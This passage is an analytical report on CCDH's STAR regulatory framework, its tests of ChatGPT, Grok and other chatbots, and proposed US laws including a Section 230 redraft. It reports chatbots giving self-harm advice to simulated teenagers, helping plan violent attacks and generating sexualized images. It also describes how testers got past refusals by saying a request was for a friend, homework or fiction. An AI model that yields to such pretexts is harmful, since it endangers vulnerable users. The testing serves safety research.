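# The Center for Countering Digital Hate's STAR framework and its advocacy on AI policy

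## What is CCDH, and what does its STAR framework ask for?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a British-American nonprofit that investigates harm on social media and in AI products, publishes the failures it finds and lobbies governments to regulate the companies behind them. In October 2026 it renamed itself the Center for Countering Digital Harm and kept its initials. Its policy programme is the STAR framework, short for Safety by Design, Transparency, Accountability and Responsibility. CCDH wrote it in 2022 as a model for social media laws and now also uses it to argue for rules on AI chatbots.

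### Origins, money and method

CCDH calls its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, its founder. A short biography, the Skoll Foundation's *Imran Ahmed*, dates its start to 2016, after Ahmed had watched antisemitism rise on the British left and a white supremacist had murdered his colleague Jo Cox, a Member of Parliament. CCDH still treats the murder as central to its history, as in the release on which Newsroom America's *Kerry Washington-Produced Documentary Tells Story Behind CCDH's Fight for Digital Accountability* (2026) is based. According to Wikipedia's *Center for Countering Digital Hate*, the company was incorporated in London in 2018 as Brixton Endeavours Limited and became the Center for Countering Digital Hate in August 2019. The same article lists four founders, including the Labour Party strategist Morgan McSweeney but not Ahmed.

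CCDH consists of two legal bodies, a charity in the United States and a nonprofit company in the United Kingdom, which share a chief executive and leadership team. CCDH says on its *About* page that philanthropic trusts and members of the public fund it, but names no donors there. Rieger (2026) reported in *Why an international advocacy group is bringing its fight … to Canada* that the Ronald S. Roadburg Foundation, a private Canadian foundation, is paying for the one-person Ottawa office that CCDH opened in September 2026.

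CCDH usually starts by testing a platform. Its researchers create test accounts and record what the platform recommends to them, or they report abusive posts and count how many the platform acts on. In one study of abuse against LGBTQ+ people, they anonymously reported 100 hateful tweets to Twitter, which failed to act on 99. That result applies only to those 100 reports; it would be a rate for the whole platform only if the researchers had drawn the tweets at random. CCDH then publishes its findings in a report, which it uses in press work, pressure on advertisers and meetings with lawmakers. It says openly that its purpose is to raise the "economic and reputational costs" of spreading harm.

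Companies and governments sometimes act after CCDH publishes its research. CCDH found that Instagram ignored nine in ten reports of abusive private messages sent to women, and it takes credit for the blocking tools Instagram later introduced, but its only evidence is that the tools came after the finding. In November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon cited its research when they announced lawsuits against the companies behind the chatbot Grok. CCDH's work has also drawn opposition. X, formerly Twitter, sued CCDH in 2023, and a federal judge dismissed the case. In 2025 US officials denied a visa to Ahmed, a lawful permanent resident, over what they called attempts to censor American companies. The writers' organisation PEN America condemned the denial as an attack on free expression.

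CCDH adopted its new name around the middle of October 2026. Newsroom America still listed a CCDH notice under the old name on 6 October, and CCDH used the new one on its page for a webinar on 19 October, *"Homework Helper" Gone Wrong* (2026). Rieger reports the rebranding without giving a reason, but it fits an earlier shift in how CCDH described its work. In 2024 CCDH said its job was to stop online hate and disinformation, while the *About* page, which predates the renaming, refers to "online harms" and names AI companies alongside social media companies.

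### How CCDH arrived at STAR

In May 2022 CCDH held a Global Summit on Online Harms in Washington with lawmakers from the European Union, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CCDH later said it had formulated STAR with those lawmakers. The first full text, CCDH's *STAR Framework* (2022), makes the more modest claim that CCDH saw a need for a framework after the summit and set one out in September. No government signed it, and it is best read as an advocacy group's model.

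CCDH then tested the idea on the public in *Public Support for Social Media Reform*, for which the polling company Survation surveyed 1,010 adults and 1,012 people aged 13 to 17 in the United States in March 2023.

| Element | Statement put to respondents, in short | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety by Design | Platforms should build products with safety as the guiding principle | 74% |
| Transparency | Platforms should be more open about algorithms and how they make money from user data | 72% |
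| Accountability | Platforms that fail to protect users should answer more to politicians and regulators | 63% |
| Responsibility | Executives and owners should face personal responsibility and prosecution for harmful negligence | 62% |

Among adults, 42% agreed with all four statements, as did 53% of teenagers. CCDH presents this as American backing for STAR, which is generous, since fewer than half of adults agreed with all four. The statements also mention no drawbacks, such as lawful posts being wrongly removed or people having to prove their age, so the results show support for the principles in the abstract. CCDH itself warns that polls of this kind suffer from acquiescence bias, the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever statement they are shown.

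The current full version of the framework is CCDH's *Building a Safe and Accountable Internet*, which describes the law as of August 2024. It turns the principles into lists of options for legislators and reviews the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia against them. It also merges Accountability and Responsibility into one chapter. In 2022, Responsibility meant penalties for companies and, separately, for their senior executives, as in health and safety law. The 2024 recommendations no longer include personal liability for executives, which appears only in CCDH's description of British law.

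### Safety by Design

Safety by Design means finding and reducing a product's foreseeable harms before release, instead of removing harmful material afterwards. CCDH's main legal tool for this is a duty of care, which requires a company to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm to users, especially children, when it designs a service. A regulator or court then judges whether the company responded reasonably to risks it knew or should have known about, and does not have to decide whether a particular post should have stayed up.

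The other demands spell out what that duty involves. Companies would have to assess how their services affect users' health and wellbeing and write a plan for each risk they identify. Independent auditors and regulators would check the work, with enough access to understand how the product operates. The strongest privacy settings and content filters would be on by default. CCDH would restrict "dark patterns", which are design features that manipulate users, such as autoplay that keeps people watching or a policy buried several pages deep. It also wants users to be able to permanently delete their accounts and data. For minors, it also asks for separate study of the risks they face, parental controls, a reporting channel with priority review, and a ban on using their data to target advertisements.

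CCDH bases its case for these requirements on how companies have handled safety when left to themselves. Discord, a chat service, added parental controls in July 2023, after press reports that predators were using it to groom teenagers. By March 2024, fewer than 1% of its underage users had a parent who used them. Instagram is the stronger example because it concerns default settings. In 2019 it promised a version of the app with "likes" switched off. According to a complaint by US state attorneys general, internal research found significant benefits for users' mental health and projected a 1% loss of advertising revenue. Instagram released the feature as an option that users had to seek out.

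CCDH does not specify how much care is enough. It sets no threshold for foreseeable harm and no schedule for audits, and it does not explain how a platform should find out which of its users are minors. A legislature that adopted its recommendations would still have to settle the most disputed points itself.

### Transparency

In 2022 CCDH sorted its transparency demands by subject: algorithms, the enforcement of platforms' own rules, and advertising. One proposal called for advertisers to publish the web domains where their ads appear, so that anyone could see which brands were funding which sites. The 2024 version sorts the demands by who receives the information.

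The public would get plain statements of what a platform prohibits and how to appeal, regular reports in a standard format (posts flagged, action taken, appeals, spending on safety), searchable libraries of viral posts and paid advertisements, and legal protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could compel companies to hand over audits, risk plans and details of product design, including the metrics that an algorithm maximises. For researchers, CCDH wants an independent authority to vet them, approve their projects, set standards for data access and protect them early on from lawsuits over research in the public interest. CCDH has a stake in that protection because it has itself been sued. Other researchers have faced obstacles too. In 2023 Twitter began charging $42,000 a month for data access that had been free, which CCDH says disrupted hundreds of research projects.

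CCDH also objects to "prevalence", a figure that companies already publish, which is the number of views of rule-breaking content divided by all views on the platform. It prefers "discoverability", which divides by only the views of content on the relevant topic. Suppose a hypothetical platform has 10 billion views in a month. Posts about dieting get 20 million of those views, including 5 million for posts that promote eating disorders, which the platform's rules prohibit. The prevalence of the prohibited posts would be 0.05%, and their discoverability would be 25%.

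- Prevalence: 5 million ÷ 10 billion = 0.05%
- Discoverability: 5 million ÷ 20 million = 25%

Prevalence hides concentration. One view in 2,000 sounds negligible, yet for people who look at dieting posts it is one view in four. Discoverability hides scale, and it depends heavily on where the researcher draws the edge of the topic. Small changes to the invented example bring this out:

| Change to the example | Prevalence | Discoverability |
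|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | 25% |
| The platform gains 10 billion views of unrelated videos | 0.025% | 25% |
| The topic becomes all health and fitness, with 500 million views | 0.05% | 1% |
| The topic has only 2,000 views, 500 of them harmful | 0.000005% | 25% |

CCDH calls discoverability a more useful and accurate measure than prevalence and does not discuss its weaknesses. It criticizes prevalence for leaving out harmful posts that a platform's rules allow, but it also defines discoverability by rule-breaking content. Neither ratio shows how many people saw the posts. Five million views may come from 5 million users who each saw one post, or from 50,000 who each saw a hundred.

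That last gap matters for CCDH's best real example. Arturo Bejár, a former head of online safety at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told Congress in 2023 that 25.3% of Instagram users in an internal survey said they had witnessed hate. Meta was meanwhile reporting a prevalence of 0.05% for hate speech. CCDH treats the difference as evidence that the public figure is misleading. Both numbers could be correct, because at a prevalence of 0.05%, someone who scrolls past 2,000 posts would see one hateful post on average. CCDH has a stronger case when it objects that Meta alone decided which of the two numbers the public would see.

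### Accountability and Responsibility

In the 2024 text, accountability is a company's obligation to explain and justify its safety measures to public institutions, and responsibility is its duty to protect users and respond to them. The demands for the two overlap almost completely. CCDH wants an independent online safety regulator that can demand information from companies, which would have to reply within a fixed period. The regulator would impose fines large enough to deter and charge the industry fees to fund enforcement. Companies would have legal immunity for what users post only if they took reasonable steps to keep their services safe. In the United States, that means rewriting Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for content provided by others, so that a company would lose its protection if it knew of a harm and failed to act.

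Heavy penalties give a company a reason to delete anything doubtful, including lawful speech. CCDH responded to this objection in 2022 by pointing to Germany's NetzDG law, which fined platforms that were slow to remove harmful content. It wrote that opponents had predicted censorship but that none had occurred so far. CCDH asserted this without citing any study of what lawful speech German users had lost.

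### Why CCDH wants all four together

In evidence to the British Parliament on the bill that became the Online Safety Act, CCDH said that all the components of STAR "need to be present" for legislation to be really effective. Its reasoning is roughly that, without transparency, outsiders can't check what companies say about their safety features. Meta's leadership said publicly that its AI tools detected 98% of violating content, while a team inside the company had concluded that automated removals accounted for 3% to 5% of views of hate speech. Without enforcement, companies can withdraw transparency when it no longer suits them, as researchers learned when Twitter raised its prices and Meta announced the closure of CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking posts. Regulators also need transparency to know what to punish, and if companies have no duty to design for safety, penalties come only after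 someone has been hurt.

The argument is persuasive as a description of how the parts support one another, but as a strict condition it goes further than CCDH's own review of existing laws. In that review, CCDH speaks well of the EU's Digital Services Act, which keeps a conditional immunity for platforms and relies on duties and fines. It also considers Britain's Online Safety Act an important step, even though researchers' access to data under it is weak. CCDH evidently thinks partial versions of STAR do some good. The United States is the only country for which it insists that nothing meaningful is possible until one particular law changes.

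All of these demands concern social media. In August 2024, almost two years after the release of ChatGPT, CCDH mentioned AI as a moderation tool that its makers oversell, a source of deepfake pornography that platforms can choose whether to remove, and a source of misleading images that European rules might require platforms to label. The refreshed framework has no chapter on generative AI. Much of it, including the content libraries and the ratios of harmful views, is designed for services where users post material for other users to see. The demand for testing before release applies more easily to AI. CCDH had already made that demand in 2022, and its *About* page now defines Safety by Design as ensuring that social media and AI products are safe before launch.

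## How does CCDH apply STAR to AI, and what do its chatbot tests show?

In *Fake Friend* (2025), a report on ChatGPT and vulnerable teenagers, CCDH told policymakers to hold AI companies to standards based on STAR, but it did not rewrite the framework for AI. When its head of public affairs presented STAR to child-safety specialists from across Europe in May 2026, the slides (Kaun, 2026) still described the four elements in social media terms, such as algorithm transparency and rule enforcement, before turning to requests about EU law. Matching CCDH's AI demands to the four elements therefore takes some inference.

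| Element | What CCDH asks of AI companies | Who makes the link |
|---|---|---|
| Safety by Design | Build in protections at every stage of development and release; enforce age limits | CCDH |
| Transparency | Report regularly on harmful prompts, safety violations, compliance with age limits and how well safeguards work; give researchers access to model outputs, safety test data and records of red teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards) | CCDH |
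| Accountability | Publish assessments of a product's risks to children and let independent experts audit them | Inferred; CCDH lists these with its transparency demands |
| Responsibility | Reduce the risks, with senior executives as well as the company answerable | Inferred; the slides name executives but propose nothing specific to AI |

Responsibility is the least developed of the four. In the slides, CCDH again includes senior executives, whose personal liability it had left out of its 2024 recommendations, but it doesn't specify what an AI executive would be liable for.

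### Safeguards for minors

CCDH is more specific about harms to children than about the safeguards companies should build. In 2025, its researchers opened ChatGPT accounts using a birth date that made them 13 and could immediately ask about self-harm. OpenAI's terms required parental consent for users under 18, but the sign-up process did not require evidence of it. CCDH wants "meaningful" age restrictions but, as in its 2024 framework, does not say how companies should establish a user's age.

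In January 2026, OpenAI said it would estimate users' ages from their activity and conversations and give those it judged to be minors a restricted version of ChatGPT. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, found that test accounts registered to adults never switched to the restricted version, even when testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The institute is part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media and gets some of its funding from AI companies whose products it tests.

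*Fake Friend* found no parental controls that worked. It advised parents to use controls where they existed and to read through chat histories with their children. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced controls that let a parent link to a teenager's account, set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

*Fake Friend* makes no recommendations on how a chatbot should respond to a child in crisis or on limits to emotional attachment, although it has a chapter on flattering, personalised chatbots and the dependence they may cause. In 2026 CCDH took up both subjects by testing OpenAI's own promises. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), the promises covered alerts to parents, safeguards on self-harm and behaviour meant to reduce emotional dependence. Such testing works only where a company has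 made promises. A law would have to specify which signs of crisis trigger an alert and what a chatbot may not say to a lonely 13-year-old. OpenAI's published rules are more specific than CCDH about what a chatbot may not say, since they bar romantic language and any suggestion that the model has feelings.

CCDH's demand for testing before release follows from Safety by Design, but CCDH does not specify what counts as passing. After the 2026 tests, it said the stakes were "too high for safeguards to fail even once", a standard that no chatbot in its published comparisons has met.

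### Tests of ChatGPT with simulated children

CCDH has published three main tests of how ChatGPT answers questions about self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, and drugs and alcohol. *Fake Friend* appeared in August 2025. *The Illusion of AI Safety*, published in October 2025, compared GPT-5, then OpenAI's new model, with GPT-4o. *Safety Not Found* appeared in November 2026.

| Report | What CCDH tested | Answers it judged harmful |
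|---|---|---|
| *Fake Friend* | GPT-4o through the API, 60 prompts sent 20 times each | 638 of 1,200 (53%) |
| *The Illusion of AI Safety* | GPT-4o and GPT-5, 120 prompts each | GPT-4o: 52 (43%); GPT-5: 63 (53%) |
| *Safety Not Found* | Free version of ChatGPT, 30 questions on each of four accounts for 13-year-olds | 49 of 120 (41%) at first; 98 of 120 (82%) after further attempts |

*Fake Friend* contains two experiments that summaries often merge. In one, researchers posed as three 13-year-olds, each with a free ChatGPT account registered in the United States. They spent up to two hours on each persona, using 20 prepared prompts and following up ChatGPT's suggestions. When it refused, they said the request was for a friend or a presentation. One account received advice on self-harm within two minutes and suicide notes within 72 minutes.

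The 53% comes from the other experiment, in which researchers sent the same 60 prompts through the API, the interface that software developers use to reach the model. Those requests did not come from the teenagers' accounts, so the figure does not measure how often ChatGPT endangered users identified as 13. CCDH's comparison suggests that the app was, if anything, worse. The app produced a harmful answer to 45 of the 60 prompts, against 36 for the API, though researchers using the app could argue with a refusal.

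Repeating each prompt 20 times adds less evidence than a sample of 1,200 suggests. All 638 harmful answers came from those 36 prompts, which could have produced at most 720. The model therefore answered those prompts harmfully 89% of the time on average, and never did so on the others. The overall percentage depends heavily on which questions CCDH wrote, and these ranged from requests for starvation diets to whether picking at skin slows healing. If CCDH had replaced ten of the prompts that never produced a harmful answer with ten more like the 36, the result would have been about 68%.

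The result also depends on how researchers coded the answers. They marked an answer as harmful if it "could result in injury or unsafe behavior". This definition is broad enough to include some factual answers, and an answer marked harmful could still contain a warning. A second researcher checked the labels and a third helped settle disagreements, but the report gives no rate of agreement. PBS reported that ChatGPT also frequently gave helpful information, such as a crisis hotline. OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT to direct people who mention self-harm to professionals or trusted friends and relatives. According to KIRO 7's *Tech Talk*, a radio newsroom ran its own check and confirmed some of CCDH's claims.

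CCDH's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o is weaker evidence. MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025) reports CCDH's explanation that OpenAI had replaced outright refusals with "safe completions", answers meant to help as far as safety allows. But GPT-5 gave only 11 more harmful answers than GPT-4o out of 120. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. GPT-4o had also scored 53% in *Fake Friend* two months earlier, the same as GPT-5 in the new test. Kaun's slides from CCDH's European briefing obscured this by giving the *Fake Friend* result as 43%. The official notes, Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026), repeat the error and present the two studies as a rise from 43% to 53%.

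GPT-5 also offered to continue the conversation in 99% of its answers, against 9% for GPT-4o, a difference too large for chance to explain. This supports CCDH's complaint that the product encourages users to keep talking, but it doesn't show that the offers were dangerous. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a separate test in which GPT-5 set out a starvation diet and then offered to write a safer one. CCDH reported the answers from that test through OpenAI's European complaints form and received one reply in two weeks.

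Futurism reported that OpenAI objected that CCDH had tested GPT-5 through the API, and pointed to its October updates. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says an update on 3 October cut inadequate responses to users in distress by 65–80%, by the company's own measure. CCDH was still citing the GPT-5 result in October 2026, when it told the New York City Council that a model OpenAI had called safer had done worse in CCDH's tests, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

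*Safety Not Found* addresses the objection about the API because its researchers used the free consumer version of ChatGPT. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* gives the fullest account of the design. In October 2026 CCDH set up accounts for 13-year-olds in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Canada, linked each to a parent's account and asked every question in a fresh conversation. Of the 120 answers, 49 (41%) were harmful. The researchers then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the 71 questions that had received safe answers, often saying the question was for homework, research or fiction, and got harmful answers to another 49. The 82% is the share of questions that received a harmful answer in either round. Because the questions, the access and the number of attempts all changed, the fall from 53% to 41% can't show that ChatGPT improved.

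OpenAI's alerts reached two of the four parents. The British parent received one and the Irish parent two, all about suicide and self-harm, while the American and Canadian parents received none. No parent received an alert about eating disorders, although CCDH judged half of the first answers on that subject harmful. CCDH's statement that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in "almost all cases" makes sense if each conversation counts as a case, but the alerts failed in only half the cases if each family counts as one.

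Independent testing supports the finding that the alerts are unreliable. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and none triggered an alert. Alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and the institute suggested that they depend on a user's history. But in CCDH's British and Irish tests, parents got alerts within 15 minutes of the first questions on suicide and self-harm, so history can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI disputed the institute's findings and defended its process for linking accounts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

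OpenAI said it was reviewing *Safety Not Found* and complained that CCDH does not apply the method consistently across AI products. That is a fair point about comparisons, since the report can't show whether ChatGPT is worse than its rivals, but it doesn't rebut the finding that an account registered to a 13-year-old could get dangerous advice.

### Violent attacks and the argument from Claude

CCDH did compare companies in *Killer Apps*, which it published with the broadcaster CNN in March 2026. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025 on 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations of politicians and bombings of synagogues. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that they used one account in the United States and one in Ireland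 and collected more than 700 responses. That is roughly 70 per chatbot. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted that the prompts contained deliberate clues such as racist remarks and antisemitic ideas. The researchers were testing whether a chatbot would connect those clues with later questions about targets and weapons.

Eight of the ten chatbots gave assistance in more than half of their responses. Perplexity did so every time and Meta AI in 97% of cases. *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, a blog post that reproduces the key findings, gives refusal rates of 54% for Snapchat's My AI and 68% for Anthropic's Claude. My AI therefore fell only narrowly below the 50% assistance threshold behind the "eight in ten" figure. Claude discouraged the user in 76% of responses, while Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases. Gizmodo called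 the findings limited in "scope and statistical rigor" but still eyebrow-raising.

Several companies said they had already changed their products. The Verge Today's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence* reports that Meta had made an unspecified fix, Microsoft had added safety features to Copilot, and Google and OpenAI had introduced new models. Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers and said conversations with its characters were fictional.

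CCDH bases its main policy argument on Claude's results. It says that because one company's chatbot usually refused, "effective safety mechanisms clearly exist" and other companies are choosing not to use them. Researchers at McGill University in Canada reached a similar conclusion in *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026). They tried to extract harmful content in 420 multi-turn conversations in English and French. Through the API, the attempts succeeded in 2% of runs against an Anthropic model, 62% against ChatGPT and 62% against Gemini. In the consumer apps, the rates were 38% for ChatGPT, 67% for Gemini and 5% for Meta AI.

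Meta AI was second worst in CCDH's test but the most resistant consumer product in the McGill audit. The results don't contradict each other, because the audit covered different harms, used a different scoring rule and came after Meta said it had made its fix. They do show that chatbot rankings from one test are a poor guide to results on a different test a few months later. Meta's result in the audit also strengthens the case that safeguards are feasible. Meta AI used a separate filter that blocked requests before the model could answer, so a company may be able to make its product safer without retraining its model.

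Neither study measured the downsides of those refusals. A chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score in both, though it would be useless to a student writing about a massacre or a teenager seeking reliable facts about drugs. Steel and colleagues left this out deliberately, arguing that competition already discourages excessive refusals. Claude's results support requiring companies to do better than most did in CCDH's test, but not requiring zero failures, since Claude itself did not refuse in about a third of responses.

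### Counting Grok's images

CCDH used a different method for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the turn of 2026, users of X asked Grok to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results publicly. CCDH could therefore sample what Grok had produced for users instead of writing its own prompts.

It drew 20,000 images at random from about 4.6 million that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January and classified them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the counts. CCDH found 12,995 sexualized images, of which 101 appeared to show children, and scaled both numbers up to the full total:

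- All sexualized images: 12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million
- Sexualized images of children: 101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

Because the random sample is so large, chance adds little uncertainty to the first estimate, perhaps 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so its range is proportionally wider, roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors could add uncertainty to both estimates.

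CCDH counted an image as sexualized if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It did not examine the prompts or original photographs or determine whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. CCDH's figure of three million sexualized images therefore doesn't measure how many real people were undressed against their will.

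A separate estimate by *The New York Times* was lower. For *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women over nine days, at least 41% of everything it posted in that time. X and xAI did not respond to their requests for comment. X had limited the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January and the following week announced a ban on putting real people in revealing clothing. Holyrood reported that 29 of the 101 images of children CCDH had found were still public on 15 January.

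### From test results to rules

Every conversation in the ChatGPT and *Killer Apps* tests was about a dangerous subject, so the tests don't show how often users encounter harm. Their percentages resemble the "discoverability" ratio that CCDH prefers for social media. Suppose teenagers have 10 million conversations a day with a chatbot and one in 1,000 concerns self-harm, eating disorders or drugs. If 41% of those 10,000 conversations produced a harmful answer, that would be 4,100 a day, or 0.04% of all conversations. A legislator could reasonably care about either number, and only the company has the data to calculate them. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) notes that OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026. CCDH's proposals would require regular reporting.

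A researcher-written prompt can still show that a safeguard fails, and CCDH's prompts were simple enough for a curious teenager to write. This supports testing before release, since a company could have found the same failures by asking the same questions. The case for audits and researcher access is also strong, because OpenAI holds records that could help settle its disagreements with critics over whether an API test represents the app and whether the company's parental alerts work.

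The case for age checks is less direct. *Safety Not Found* used accounts that listed the user's age as 13, and ChatGPT still gave harmful answers to 41% of the questions on the first attempt. Better age checks would not have prevented those answers, because OpenAI already had the users' stated age. Such checks would protect children only if the version of ChatGPT for minors were much safer.

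## Which US laws does CCDH want, and would they reach AI?

In 2024 CCDH said that meaningful safety and accountability were impossible in the United States unless Congress changed Section 230. Its 2026 list, *CCDH's End of Year Wish List for Congress*, names six bills and does not mention Section 230. One of the six, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), is mainly about social media, and the other five would apply to AI in different ways. None of the six had passed both houses of Congress when CCDH published the list on 28 August.

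| Bill | What it would do | Would it reach chatbots? | Status on 28 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KOSA (Senate version) | Give platforms a duty of care towards minors | Mostly not | Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 5 August |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Limit chatbots' memory, push notifications and use of minors' data | Yes | Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 5 August |
| CHATBOT Act | Require family accounts, parental consent for teenagers and protective default settings | Yes | Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 5 August |
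| AI LEAD Act | Let people sue over harm from AI systems under product liability law | Yes | No committee vote |
| DEFIANCE Act | Let people sue over sexual deepfakes and intimate images shared without consent | Only where someone uses one to make such images | Senate passed it on 13 January; no House committee vote |
| NO FAKES Act | Protect people's voices and likenesses from unauthorised AI replicas | Only where someone uses one to make a replica | Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June |

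### Section 230 and CCDH's redraft

Section 230 protects online services in two ways. Subsection (c)(1) bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but usually not the website. Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith, even if the Constitution protects that material from government censorship.

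Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gave the Senate a short history of Section 230 in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026). Before 1996, a court held in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* that a service could become liable as a publisher by trying to curate what its users posted. Subsection (c)(2) removed that liability. But the older law also held distributors liable if they knew about particular harmful material and did nothing. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled in *Zeran v. America Online* that Section 230 protected online services even if they knew about such material and didn't act.

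CCDH's proposal would restore something close to the older rule for distributors. It comes from the legal scholar Mary Anne Franks, who would grant immunity under (c)(1) only if three conditions hold:

- The lawsuit is about speech and not conduct.
- Someone else provided all of the speech, and the service did not solicit or encourage it.
- The service has not shown deliberate indifference to harm the speech caused, meaning that it did not know of the harm and fail to act.

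CCDH turned these conditions into draft legislation. The draft changes Section 230(c)(1) by replacing the word "information" with "speech", requiring that another person "wholly" provided it, and adding an exception for deliberate indifference to "harm". It barely changes (c)(2). A new third clause removes all of the section's protections from a service that is deliberately indifferent to "unlawful material or conduct".

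Posts that promote extreme dieting can harm a reader without breaking any law. A service that knew about the harm and ignored it would lose its immunity for those posts under the first clause, but the third clause would not apply because it covers only unlawful material. When material is unlawful, the third clause goes further than the first, because the service would also lose its protection for removing posts. CCDH does not say whether the service would lose that protection only in a case about the unlawful material or in every case. If it lost the protection in every case, a service that ignored one illegal post could face lawsuits from users whose posts it had taken down, which would discourage the moderation CCDH wants.

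The word "harm" would also affect lawful speech. A service that loses immunity can still win the lawsuit, because the plaintiff needs a valid legal claim and the First Amendment protects a great deal of harmful speech. Many suits over lawful posts would therefore fail, but the service would have to pay to defend them, and deleting the posts would be cheaper. CCDH could reduce this problem by writing "unlawful" in both clauses, but it would then give up much of its leverage over the eating disorder content it often cites as a reason for reform.

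Three examples show how the conditions would work:

| Example | Is it speech? | Did someone else provide all of it? | Was the service deliberately indifferent? | Immune under the redraft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user posts a defamatory claim, and the service does not know about it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grindr receives more than 100 complaints about a stalker and refuses to act | Partly, since stalking is also conduct | The profiles, yes | Very probably | Very probably not |
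| A chatbot writes dangerous advice | Probably | No | Makes no difference | No |

The second example is a real case, *Herrick v. Grindr*. A stalker impersonated Matthew Herrick on the dating app Grindr, and Herrick sent the company more than 100 complaints. Grindr used Section 230 to get his lawsuit dismissed. Under the redraft, Herrick could probably have argued that Grindr was legally responsible for what happened to him, though he might still have lost. The outcome of the first example would also change if the person defamed sent a detailed complaint and the service ignored it.

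Because CCDH's wording includes the word "wholly", an AI company would lose immunity if its model contributed any part of a chatbot's answer, even if the company argued that the user provided the answer by asking for it or that the websites in the model's training data did. The company might still qualify for immunity if the chatbot reproduced someone else's web page word for word.

### What critics say about changing the law

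The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on Section 230 on 18 March 2026. According to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, senators from both parties largely rejected full repeal but agreed little on smaller changes.

Daphne Keller, who directs a programme on platform regulation at Stanford, told the senators that platforms already receive huge numbers of false complaints from people who want lawful posts removed. The senders include governments and companies targeting their competitors, and platforms have strong incentives to comply. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute said that, without Section 230, platforms would probably remove damaging allegations that later turned out to be true.

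Both were mainly criticising repeal, and CCDH's proposal is narrower. CCDH says it would give companies a reason to behave better without making them liable for everything their users say, regardless of fault. That reply is reasonable up to a point, since a service that investigated a complaint and had good grounds for leaving the post up would not be deliberately indifferent. But a false complaint would still put the service on notice, and investigating it would cost more than deleting the post.

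The objection about legal costs is harder for CCDH to answer. Section 230 often lets a judge dismiss a case early. But deliberate indifference depends on what a company's staff knew and did, so the two sides would often have to search internal records before a judge could decide whether the immunity applied. Keller gave the example of Veoh, a competitor to YouTube that won its lawsuit but went bankrupt in the process. The redraft has no exemption for small services.

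Farid Johnson suggested that, if Congress did amend Section 230, it should make immunity conditional on following rules for transparency, privacy and interoperability (letting users take their data and contacts to another service). CCDH lists a similar option in its 2024 framework. A small company would find clear standards like these easier to follow than a test of what it knew about each harmful post.

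### Whether chatbots have immunity now

Congress may not need to change Section 230 to make AI companies liable for what their chatbots write. Carson argues that the current law does not protect them, because it covers only information provided by "another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. An AI company selects the training data, fine-tunes the model and decides how to deploy it, so it is at least partly responsible for the answer. A website that hosts AI-generated text posted by its users might still be immune.

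Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* agrees that Section 230 does not shield generative AI, but notes that others disagree and the question is unsettled. The group, which campaigns for free expression and open technology, is otherwise sceptical of many of the new chatbot bills. Carson wants Congress to settle the question because *Zeran* showed how far judges could extend Section 230's immunity.

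If Carson's reading is right, CCDH's redraft would change little for a company like OpenAI, which would be liable for its own model's answers under either version. It would affect platforms that host AI material made elsewhere more. Grok is a mixed case because commonly owned businesses generated the images and published them on X.

### KOSA

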